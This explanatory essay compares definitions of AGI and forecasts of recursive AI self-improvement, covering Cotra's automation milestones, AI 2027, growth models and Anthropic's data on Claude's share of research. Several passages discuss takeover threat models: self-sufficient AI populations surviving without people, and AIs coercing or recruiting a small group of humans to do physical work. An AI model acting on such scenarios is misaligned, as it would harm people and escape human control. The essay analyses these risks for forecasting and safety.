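The self-revision axis also accounts for who did the work, giving equal weight to proposing a change, carrying it out and checking it. If an agent proposes a change unprompted, writes 90% of the new code and runs half of the checks automatically, the revision counts as 80% autonomous. These stages correspond to doing the steps and judging the result. The calculation leaves out who set the overall goal and who paid for the chips.

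The scale has six levels:

- **AAI-0** is fixed automation that follows a script.
- **AAI-1** is a language-model agent that uses several tools on limited tasks.
- **AAI-2** improves itself in at least one field for a week. It also keeps 80% of its score for a week while the software around it changes, without human repairs.
- **AAI-3**, or "Baby AGI", improves itself at a set minimum rate in several fields, and finds and learns to use a new kind of tool.
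- **AAI-4**, full AGI, matches human professionals in every family of tasks and sustains that rate of improvement.
- **AAI-5**, superintelligence, outperforms teams of experts.

A model that matched professionals at everything but never improved itself would not be AGI on this scale. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), which also uses the scale, goes further and describes AAI-4 simply as sustained, autonomous self-improvement across varied tests. Self-improvement always comes before AGI on this scale because Chojecki made it part of the definition, so the order is not evidence that a human-level system would improve itself.

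He also proves a theorem, which he presents as formal support for the intuition that superintelligence is only a matter of time once someone has built a good enough baby AGI. It states that an AAI-3 agent will reach AAI-4 and then AAI-5 after a finite amount of time and spending if six conditions hold:

1. The rate of self-improvement keeps rising. When *k* is that rate, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, then *dk/dR ≥ a(1 − k)^b*, where *a* is positive and *b* lies between 0 and 1.
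2. Spending never falls below some positive rate.
3. Every axis score that is below the next threshold rises by at least a fixed amount for each unit of spending.
4. The agent continues to pass the tests of coping with changed software and adopting new tools.
5. It goes on finding useful tools and revisions at a positive rate.
6. Its results relative to human experts improve by at least a fixed amount per unit of spending, in every family of tasks, until they are superhuman.

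The proof depends almost entirely on these conditions. Suppose an agent scores 0.7 for planning and AGI requires 0.9. If each million dollars adds at least 0.01, the agent needs at most $20 million to reach that score. The third condition assumes that the score will keep rising, so the proof doesn't explain why it should. The sixth does the same for superhuman performance. Chojecki describes the progression as "calculus plus monotonicity", provided the conditions hold. Thorstad disputes that gains will continue at a steady rate.

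A further problem is that no real agent could meet the condition on the rate of self-improvement as written. The condition has to hold however many resources the agent uses, so the combined score would have to rise faster and faster without end, yet it cannot exceed 1. Chojecki could repair this by requiring the acceleration only until the agent reaches AAI-5, but the theorem would still assume steady progress towards every threshold and a continued supply of resources.

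### Whether AGI is already here

Claims that AGI already exists often rest on breadth alone. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGI because they could discuss a wide range of topics, perform many kinds of tasks and work in several languages. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality is essential but responded that a model must also be reliable, and they rated the same models as Emerging AGI.

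The dispute resumed after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The policy analyst Dean Ball claimed it was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, disagreed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She pointed out that the model could not yet run a profitable vending machine. She thought AI agents surpassed experts at single tasks but did worse on long, open-ended projects, partly because they were poor at learning on the job.

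Their disagreement depends partly on how one counts work. Suppose a model drafts better contracts than most lawyers when someone gives it the right documents, but cannot conduct a negotiation that lasts for months. It may outperform lawyers at most of their separate tasks, but it does not outperform them at the whole job. The charter's word "autonomous" is a reason to count whole jobs, because a model that only does separate tasks needs a person to choose them and put the results together.

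Models have since become much more capable. Genewein and colleagues, whose report includes work from November 2026, mention that AI has constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They still call current models "not yet general enough" to be AGI. By their definition, extraordinary results in mathematics and programming cannot make up for mediocre performance across many other tasks. They list continual learning, which means learning from experience while in use, among the abilities that researchers are trying to add.

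The same models can therefore pass one test and fail another:

| Definition | Autonomy | Self-improvement | Are recent models AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Breadth alone** (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Not required | Not required | Yes, since 2023 |
| **OpenAI's charter** | Required | Not mentioned | Ball thought Claude Opus 4.5 was, and Cotra did not |
| **Competent AGI** (Morris and colleagues) | On a separate scale | Not required | Not yet, according to Genewein and colleagues |
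| **The ten-part test** (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not tested | A separate milestone, Recursive AI | GPT-5 was not, and later models have no official score |
| **AAI-4** (Chojecki) | Required | Required | Only if they also improve themselves at the set rate |

More evidence about the models could settle some of these questions, such as how they currently score on the ten-part test, but not whether AGI has to be autonomous, which is a choice about how to use the word. Cotra finds "AGI" so vague that she tries to avoid it, and suggests asking instead whether AI systems could carry on if there were no people left.

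## Ajeya Cotra's test: what happens when the humans are removed

Ajeya Cotra asks how much output an organisation would lose if its people disappeared, rather than comparing AI with a human mind. She first used the idea in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026 to make a forecast precise. She defined full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She called the figure "pretty arbitrary", and in April she placed it on a longer scale.

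### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

To explain the scale, Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, uses the example of farming. Without tractors and other machines, harvests would probably shrink by well over 90%. Without people they would shrink by 100%, because the machines would stand idle. Every major sector of the economy has always depended on people in this way. Cotra names three points at which that would change:

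- Adequacy is the first point at which machines alone produce anything. Losing the people would still be catastrophic, but output would not fall to zero.
- Parity is the first point at which losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people would. People may still be better at many important tasks.
- Supremacy is the first point at which output would rise if the people left. Chess has reached it, since computers playing alone win more games per dollar than teams of computers and people.

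In April, Cotra thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy. She expected that if teams of AI agents replaced all the human researchers, the agents would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She was not certain, because tens of thousands of agents writing bad code might still advance AI a little over several years. She placed her 25% criterion somewhat beyond parity.

### One laboratory at four dates

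Suppose a laboratory's staff could make 10 units of research progress a month with only the AI of 2020. The staff stays the same while the AI improves:

| Date | Output with both | Without people | Without AIs | Loss without people | Loss without AIs | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 20 | 1 | 10 | 95% | 50% | Adequacy |
| **2** | 50 | 12 | 10 | 76% | 80% | Parity |
| **3** | 200 | 160 | 10 | 20% | 95% | Loss below 25% |
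| **4** | 1,000 | 1,050 | 10 | None (a 5% gain) | 99% | Supremacy |

At the second date, the laboratory has reached parity because its AIs alone would produce more than its people alone. It still depends heavily on its people at parity, since it would lose three-quarters of its output without them.

The two losses at the first date add up to 145% because 45% of the output is counted in both. People alone produce 10 units and AIs alone produce 1, but together they produce 20. The other 9 units, which are 45% of the 20, depend on both and are lost when either is removed.

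The losses can also add up to less than 100% if the people and the AIs could each do most of the work alone. Imagine a laboratory that produces 100 units with both, 90 without AIs and 80 without people. Removing the people would reduce its output by 20%, so it meets the 25% criterion, but removing the AIs would reduce it by only 10%, so it has not reached parity. Cotra's order is therefore a prediction and does not follow from her definitions. It is a reasonable prediction, because a company whose AIs could do that much alone would probably run many more copies of them, and its people could not keep up.

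The result also depends on what the AI-only laboratory is compared with. Redwood Research's post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* defines parity by comparing losing the people with going back to the AI of 2020. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, which asks roughly when a company would rather have only its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. If that team could make 30 units of progress a month, the laboratory in the table would fail this test at the second date and pass it at the third.

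### Research without people, on hardware that needs them

Cotra applies the scale to AI research and AI production, the two sectors she expects to set the pace for all the others. AI production covers chips, chip factories, the suppliers of factory equipment, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI systems. Each sector has three thresholds, making six milestones in total.

If only the researchers in the example left at the third date, their AIs would go on developing new models at 80% of the usual rate. But the AIs would still depend on human engineers in chip factories and on human crews who repair the power grid. If those crews left too, research would stop when the power failed. Recursive self-improvement in software is therefore a much weaker claim than self-sufficiency.

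People can keep a role in research that meets the 25% criterion. In January, Cotra imagined researchers giving broad goals, such as finding algorithms that learn from less data, to teams of thousands of agents. The agents would run dozens of experiments across hundreds of chips without further help. Researchers would still set the goals, but the company would lose less than a quarter of its progress if people stopped setting them.

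A research loop without people might also slow down until production caught up. Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that with a fixed supply of computing power, experiments could become a bottleneck, and some new algorithms might emerge only in larger training runs.

Cotra expects automated research to lead to automated production. In Planned Obsolescence, she estimates that research parity would in effect give the world millions of AI researchers instead of thousands, and that supremacy could follow within another year. The resulting AIs would probably need far less data than current systems to learn new skills, including how to operate robots, mine ore and make chips. Automating production would then mainly require using AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

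In that sequence, recursive self-improvement comes first and produces the broad abilities, including physical skills that many definitions of AGI leave out. The weak point is the assumption that AIs that excel at AI research will soon learn everything else, and Lambert and Reed would both dispute it.

Cotra thinks production supremacy would require so many skills that people would by then be "worse than useless" at achieving any physical goal with a checkable outcome. Every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

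### A self-sufficient AI population

AI could survive without people well before it reaches production supremacy. In January, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence about a self-sufficient AI population, which consists of AI systems and the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them. If every human suddenly died, this population could keep making copies of itself indefinitely.

This is more demanding than production adequacy, which requires only some output. If automated factories could replace only 90 of every 100 chips that wore out, they would pass the adequacy test, but the AI population would slowly shrink.

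A self-sufficient AI population could at first run more copies by making its software more efficient. Eventually it would exhaust those gains and have to expand physically. Robots would mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips, then build data centres and power plants. The AIs would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and prepare for rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects this to require new science far beyond what people know.

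AI's self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. AIs might be able to run every power plant through robots while people still did that work and few robots existed. If the people died, the grid might fail before the AIs could build the robots they needed. The same AIs might survive if companies had already installed the robots.

Cotra considers it an advantage that her test depends on deployment, whereas Morris and colleagues count only what a system can do. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate production as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Anyone who expects a much longer delay disagrees with her about how AI will develop, and she wants forecasts to reveal that disagreement.

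Her choice also suits her purpose of judging whether AI systems could take over the world. AIs that killed everyone while they still needed people to keep the power on would destroy themselves too. But AIs might control the world before they were self-sufficient, by forcing or persuading people to do the physical work. Cotra therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before introducing safeguards.

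Cotra prefers this milestone to AGI because its definition is harder to weaken. Two people can agree that a model matches humans at "virtually all" cognitive tasks while imagining very different systems. It is much clearer what it would mean for AI to outlive humanity. She thinks many people who believe AGI already exists would find it absurd that AI could reach this milestone within ten years.

### Forecasts and revisions

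In January 2026, Cotra estimated a 10% chance that AI research would meet the 25% criterion by the end of the year, and a 2.5% chance that self-sufficient AI would exist by then. She thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

Within two months, she decided her forecasts for software engineering had been too conservative. She had expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. In February, METR, the AI evaluation organisation where she works, estimated the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a wide margin of error. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours. She kept her 10% estimate for full automation because research also requires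 judgment and creativity, but she thought it much more likely within three to five years than in 2026.

In April, Cotra expected research adequacy within a couple of years. Redwood Research gives her median forecasts as early 2030 for research parity and mid-2032 for production parity. Redwood's own medians are early 2031 and late 2034, although its second milestone also includes the ability to win wars.

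The gap between two medians tends to overstate the typical delay between the milestones, because each step has some chance of taking very long and these chances accumulate. The two and a half years between Cotra's medians are therefore not a forecast of how long production would lag behind research. In the Redwood post, the median for AI that beats the top experts in every important field of research is about three and a half years after the median for research parity, but the forecast delay is only about 1.75 years if research parity arrives before 2035.

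Cotra's April dates may already be outdated. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led her to conclude, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), that the evidence pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects self-sufficiency to take much longer. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and puts his median at 50 years. He would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, so the two disagree mostly about the physical world. Lee's example is Starship, a company whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere when he visited six years earlier. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still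 not everywhere.

Lee thinks humanoid robots face harder problems because they lack the touch and precision of a human hand and break down too often. A robot that needs a new elbow motor every week costs too much to replace a worker. Cotra suspects that the robots' software limits them more than their bodies do. If so, better AI could make existing designs useful.

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* reports that humanoid robot production is growing rapidly, but from a very small base, and that most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. These figures support Lee's view that production still depends on people, but they are only weak evidence about how quickly useful robots would spread.

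### Whether anyone could run the test

No company will fire its researchers just to measure the effect. Cotra expects adequacy to pass unnoticed, because nobody would hand research over to AIs that could barely manage it. Smaller experiments are possible, such as the eight-day run of AIDE², but eight days is too short to show whether the system depends on people for something they do only every few months, such as abandoning a failing line of research.

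The answer also depends on how long the remaining system has to adapt. Suppose the laboratory in the example loses its staff at the first date. After a week, the AIs are still finishing experiments that people had planned, and output has hardly fallen, so the laboratory passes the test of adequacy. After three months, the AIs are stuck and produce nothing, so it fails. After two years of trial and error, they make 1 unit of progress a month, and it passes again.

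Redwood Research's version of production parity allows a brief period for repurposing robots and factories, but no AI progress during that period. Without that restriction, AIs that could not run the factories when the people left might pass the test later by improving. If the AIs disappeared instead, the staff would also need time to adapt, since engineers who had relied on AI for years would be slow to write code by hand.

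If AIs failed after the humans were removed, that would not necessarily show they are less capable than people, who could fail the same test. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of the workers' knowledge is not written down. Cotra replies that companies will have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that future systems may be able to work out what is missing by experiment.

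Anyone who applies the test also has to specify which rules would still apply after the humans are removed. If each training run still needed a person's approval, research would stop even if the AIs could do all of it.

Cotra also suggests estimating how many people the current AI population needs to keep running, which doesn't require removing anyone. Researchers could go through the supply chain, record which tasks people still do, and track how the total changes. She guesses that the number is in the tens of millions today and thinks it might eventually fall to thousands, with AI directing unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee expects it to stay much higher, because even if robots do 99% of a job, a mine in Chile still needs somebody in Chile for the rest. The number matters for safety because an AI population that needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people could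 rely on a small group that it had coerced or that had willingly taken its side.

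## AI 2027 and growth models: which milestone comes first

Cotra expects AI to automate AI research before it has the broad skills needed to run mines and factories. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known forecast with this order. In its scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates first its coding and then its research, and has superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. In a supplement, they assumed that AI able to do all the coding would make AI research 5 times as fast, and that AI able to replace the best researchers would make it 25 times as fast.

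### Five milestones and their dates

Several of the same forecasters later turned the scenario's reasoning into a mathematical model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has five milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| **Automated Coder** | Replace a project's entire coding staff | Coding |
| **Superhuman AI Researcher** | Replace all the human researchers as well | AI research |
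| **Superintelligent AI Researcher** | Beat the project's best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median one | AI research |
| **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** | Match or beat the top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| **Superintelligence** | Beat the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional | Virtually all cognitive tasks |

The step from coder to researcher depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding makes experiments quicker to set up, but this helps less and less as the chips become fully used. Further progress then has to come from choosing better experiments.

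The forecasters estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive by extending a trend. In August 2026, for example, Kokotajlo guessed that AI already let engineers code twice as fast, that the gain over unaided speed doubled every five months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would mark the milestone. On these guesses, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times unaided speed. That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which would put the milestone in the spring of 2028.

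These dates have moved back and forth. The December 2025 model gave a median of 2032 for full coding automation, up from 2027 or 2028 in the team's previous model, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's own median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

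The largest change came in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows down. They attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. Three months earlier, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance even in the most aggressive version of their model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but not its size, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

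The new dates depend heavily on the estimated speed-up, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises an earlier, pre-November version of the model, in which a single setting for how quickly time horizons accelerate could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

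### Whether research skill produces general ability

The order of the milestones stayed the same through all these revisions, partly because of how they are defined. AI research is a cognitive task, so an AI that matches the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks can almost certainly do AI research at that level too. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is therefore very unlikely to arrive before the Superhuman AI Researcher. The forecast could still be wrong about the gap between them, which might be months or decades.

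Mowshowitz expects a short gap because a company could use its AI researchers to build better AIs. This would produce broad ability if, as Cotra expects, the AI researchers found a way to learn from far less data. The company could use the same method to teach a model contract law, accounting or jet engine repair, even if the AIs that found it knew nothing about those subjects. Without such a discovery, research ability is less closely linked to general ability, and the AI Futures Project calls its own conversion from one to the other "very rough".

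The main case for a long gap comes from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the economist Tom Cunningham of METR. It distinguishes narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which the rest of the economy needs. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. An AI might become extraordinarily good at making training cheaper while its medical judgment hardly improved, because good data on patients takes years to collect. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, and expect it to favour work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics. But they acknowledge that a narrow system might happen to discover an algorithm that learns from little data while in use, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

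Others would put general judgment before good research. The newsletter The Attack Surface points out that there is no answer key for which scientific ideas will matter, and that even experienced scientists can't reliably pick them. Training that relies on automatic scores may therefore never teach research taste. An AI might instead have to acquire it as people do, from wide experience of problems with no clear answer, and by then it might have sound judgment about many other things.

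Research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, may be easier to train in AI research than in most sciences because feedback comes faster. A researcher who chooses a poor experiment often finds out within days, and a laboratory can train a model on thousands of such choices. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggest that Claude Opus 5 already matches human experts at research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers. They give little evidence of how well it would choose a research programme that might take two years to produce results.

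Both sides could be right if they mean different things by AGI. An AI could match the median skilled adult at most tasks, which Morris and colleagues call Competent AGI, while people still chose the most important experiments. Automated research might come next, followed by expert-level ability in every field. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) would then come after Competent AGI but before AGI defined as expert-level ability in every field.

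### The feedback equation

The length of the gap depends on how much automated research speeds up progress. Growth models represent this as a loop in which research improves AI software and better software contributes more to research, while new ideas get harder to find.

Cunningham and colleagues measure software by its algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which doubles when developers need half as much computing to train a model of the same ability. Between 2019 and 2026, the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700. If the number of people and chips stays fixed, a simple version of the model is:

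*dA/dt = kA^s*

The left side is the rate at which researchers improve the software, *k* is a constant, and *s* is the strength of the feedback, which is the sum of two effects. The first is the direct effect of past discoveries on the search for new ones, which is well below 1 in traditional industries because ideas get harder to find. The second is the effect of better software on the AI's ability, multiplied by the effect of that ability on the pace of discovery. If *s* is greater than 1, growth accelerates without any more people or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. Progress slows when *s* is less than 1, unless people keep adding resources.

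Imagine two laboratories whose software efficiency first doubles in 12 months. In both, the direct effect of past discoveries is 0.4:

- In the first laboratory, the effect through AI is 0.8, so *s* is 1.2. Each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. The second takes 10.4 months, the third 9.1, and the eleventh only 3.
- In the second laboratory, the effect through AI is 0.4, so *s* is 0.8. Each doubling takes about 15% more time than the one before. The second takes 13.8 months, the third 15.8, and the eleventh 4 years.

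AI does useful research in both laboratories, and both have a feedback loop. In this model, an explosion follows only above the critical value, whereas Good thought one would certainly follow once machines designed better machines.

The strength can also change over time, because AI might improve one part of the training process much faster than another. If half the cost of training comes from writing code, which AI can make almost free, and the other half from a step AI can't improve, efficiency doubles and then stalls. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

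### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the critical value with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. Algorithmic efficiency and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of resources has brought roughly one doubling of efficiency. Given how strongly efficiency raises the index, acceleration sustains itself if one extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for acceleration to sustain itself, switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

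The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated, so the true figure is probably lower.

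However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would be worth 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the returns are probably increasing. In a note for METR (2026), two of them discuss several reasons why an acceleration might fade, but they do not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

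The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. He argues that impressive gains on benchmarks shrink in real research, that each step needs exponentially more resources, and that developers may need better AI just to maintain the current pace. His estimate is compatible with the economists' threshold if the staff's figure is far too high. By that threshold, the loop would be about 5 to 10 times too weak if the 16 points had made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive.

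Naam also wrote in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. Six weeks later, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled. In response, Cotra calculated by simple extrapolation that if the acceleration compounds, it leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's estimate is strong evidence against the view that AI barely affects the pace of research, but weaker evidence against Naam's main claim, because a single speed-up can come from a feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself. In the second laboratory above, for example, better AI raises the rate of discovery every year, but each doubling still takes longer than the last.

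*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) makes a related argument by comparing research to an orchard. An AI agent is like a robot that picks the low apples and leaves the high ones to people. The robot may clear the lower branches in a day, and running it for longer then adds almost nothing. Early success by AI agents could therefore mislead people about how long the gains will last. But if each new model can reach higher branches, the gains continue, so how fast that reach grows matters more than how quickly today's agents run out of work.

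### Work that only people can do

Even a strong loop is subject to the bottlenecks that Thorstad described. Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, shows how much they limit the overall speedup. Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, and 5 of them are spent on work that AI can't speed up, such as meetings to decide which model to train next. If AI does the other 95 weeks of work 10 times as fast, the project takes 14.5 weeks, which is 6.9 times as fast overall. If AI does that work 100 times as fast, the project takes about 6 weeks, or 16.8 times as fast. Even if AI did it instantly, the project would still take 5 weeks, so the overall speedup can't exceed 20 times.

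A company could raise this limit by changing how it works. Its staff could review a sample of the results, or hold one meeting for ten projects. If the fixed work fell from 5 weeks to 1, the limit would rise from 20 times to 100. People might also stay in some roles longer than the work requires. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost, but they add that companies might still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. The choice to keep people in those roles would then limit the company's speed.

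### Chips

If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them would be waiting to run experiments. This could matter a great deal since, by one estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments.

Whether more research labor can make up for scarce chips is an open question. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Researchers and chips could easily replace each other in one version of their model, but not in a second version, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models. If the second version is right, adding many AI researchers would help little until more chips arrived.

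Chips may also limit the gains from better algorithms. Many past improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. If that continues, automated researchers could invent methods that bring little benefit until someone builds bigger data centres. However, researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. If chips were scarce and AI labour abundant, researchers would have reason to look for methods that work at a small scale. Lifland made a similar point in December 2025, suggesting that laboratories with vast amounts of AI labour would move to research that needs fewer experiments.

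More capable AI also earns more money, which companies can spend on more chips. This second loop could keep progress accelerating when software improvements alone could not. But it involves construction, which is slower than software work and easier to block. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

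### The time each cycle takes

The feedback equation treats progress as continuous, but a laboratory has to finish one model before that model can help with the next. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses the term "generation time" for the length of one cycle of improvement. In some growth models, capability rises towards infinity by a fixed date. Ord proves that when improvement comes in steps, this can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, however large the gain from each cycle.

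Cycles that each take half as long as the last, like the doublings in the earlier example of hyperbolic growth, would meet this condition. But if every cycle doubles an AI's ability and none can take less than a month, at most 12 cycles fit into a year, so ability can grow at most 4,096-fold a year. If the minimum is six months, ability can grow at most fourfold a year.

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get close to zero. An agent can redesign its own harness in seconds, but a better method of pretraining takes months to develop, and a new kind of chip-making machine takes decades. The fast cycles soon run out of improvements unless the slow ones supply better models and chips, much as AIDE² levelled off with a fixed language model. He therefore finds it plausible that progress in an explosion would accelerate while cycles got shorter, settle into exponential growth once they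 could get no shorter, and finally level off.

His argument also limits how much a measured feedback strength can show. A value above 1 today is some evidence that an explosion will happen, but the strength could fall later or the cycles could stop getting shorter. An explosion is still possible if the value is below 1, because the strength could rise.

Even so, RSI could still be fast by ordinary standards. Ord himself points out that if AI made progress only ten times as fast and it never accelerated further, a decade of change would take a year, which could be dangerous. A fourfold gain every year would also soon transform AI. A minimum generation time is a much better argument against superintelligence within days than within a few years.

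### What experts expect

Forecasts about the speed of RSI are easy to confuse with forecasts about its autonomy. In an August 2025 METR study, AI experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth of effective compute would speed up threefold by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028.

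Clark's 60% is much higher than the experts' 20%, partly because he made his forecast nine months later, with more evidence. He was also answering a different question. An AI might be able to build its successor but not be allowed to, and if it were allowed, the work might take as long as it takes people. Someone could therefore accept both forecasts without contradiction.

Experts convened by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2025 also disagreed about speed. Some expected automated research to accelerate progress sharply, while others expected bottlenecks to hold it back. Because they started from different assumptions, new evidence may not settle the disagreement. For example, if AI wrote nearly all of a laboratory's code and progress barely sped up, a sceptic could take this as proof of a bottleneck, while a believer could reply that the speed-up will come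 once AI also does the last few tasks.

Views on RSI also seem to depend on where people work. Interviews by The Attack Surface suggest that many leading AI researchers sincerely believe RSI is a few years away, and that people outside the top companies, for example at universities, are more sceptical. The company researchers' confidence is useful evidence because they see unreleased models before anyone else, but it isn't decisive because they also work among people who share their expectations and profit from them.

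### Fast with people, or slow without them

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* gives a way to separate autonomy from speed. Its model uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. This number is the gain that better AI could bring to research, multiplied by the fraction of that gain that survives the development process and divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Improvements build on themselves from cycle to cycle if the number is above 1, and their effects fade if it is below 1.

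The surviving fraction is the operational closure described earlier, and it belongs to the whole development process and not to the AI model. Suppose two companies have equally good AI, which could return twice as much as rising difficulty takes away:

- The first company has no human researchers, but many of its agents' results fail their tests or wait for chips. Only 40% of the potential gain gets through, so its reproduction number is 0.8, and improvements fade.
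- The second company employs people to choose among the results and put the best ones into the next model. They do this well enough that 80% gets through. Its reproduction number is 1.6, and improvements build on themselves.

The loop could start to sustain itself before or after AGI, because a reproduction number of 1 does not correspond to any particular level of intelligence. It could also depend on more than one company. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.5 from copying the other, the pair has a combined number of 1.2. Together they would sustain the loop, although neither could do so alone. Buying more chips or hiring more staff can speed up progress without changing the number, so rapid progress doesn't prove that a loop sustains itself.

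Even a self-sustaining loop may be slow if its cycles are long. With a reproduction number of 1.6, an initial gain takes about five cycles to grow tenfold. That would be about 15 years for a fully autonomous system that had to wait three years for new chips in every cycle, but about 15 months for a company with human reviewers and three-month cycles.

As the AI produced more results, the human reviewers at such a company would fall behind, less of the gain would get through, and the company would have to replace them or slow down. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* allows for this by letting closure fall as the volume of work grows. But by Amdahl's law, a company whose people do a fixed 5% of the work can still approach 20 times its old speed before it faces that choice. RSI can therefore be fast while people still do some of the work, and it can be slow even when it is fully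 autonomous.

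## Anthropic and OpenAI: how much AI research the models do themselves

How fast a self-improvement loop could run at an AI company depends partly on how much of the company's research its models already do. Outsiders struggle to measure this because companies keep their code, their experiments and often their best models private. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on their own work, and METR examined Anthropic's internal data. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code and runs many of its experiments, but people still choose the problems.

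### Four results from Anthropic

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, gives four results that left different parts of the work to Claude:

| Result | Who set the goal | What Claude did | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of code** | Engineers | Wrote more than 80% of the merged code | Engineers, with help from an automated Claude reviewer |
| **Speed test** | The people who designed the test | Made a training script about 52 times as fast | A timer and a fixed set of correctness checks |
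| **Supervision project** | Researchers, who chose the problem | Designed and ran every experiment | A scoring rule that people had written |
| **Next-step test** | Researchers | Suggested what to try next | Another Claude model |

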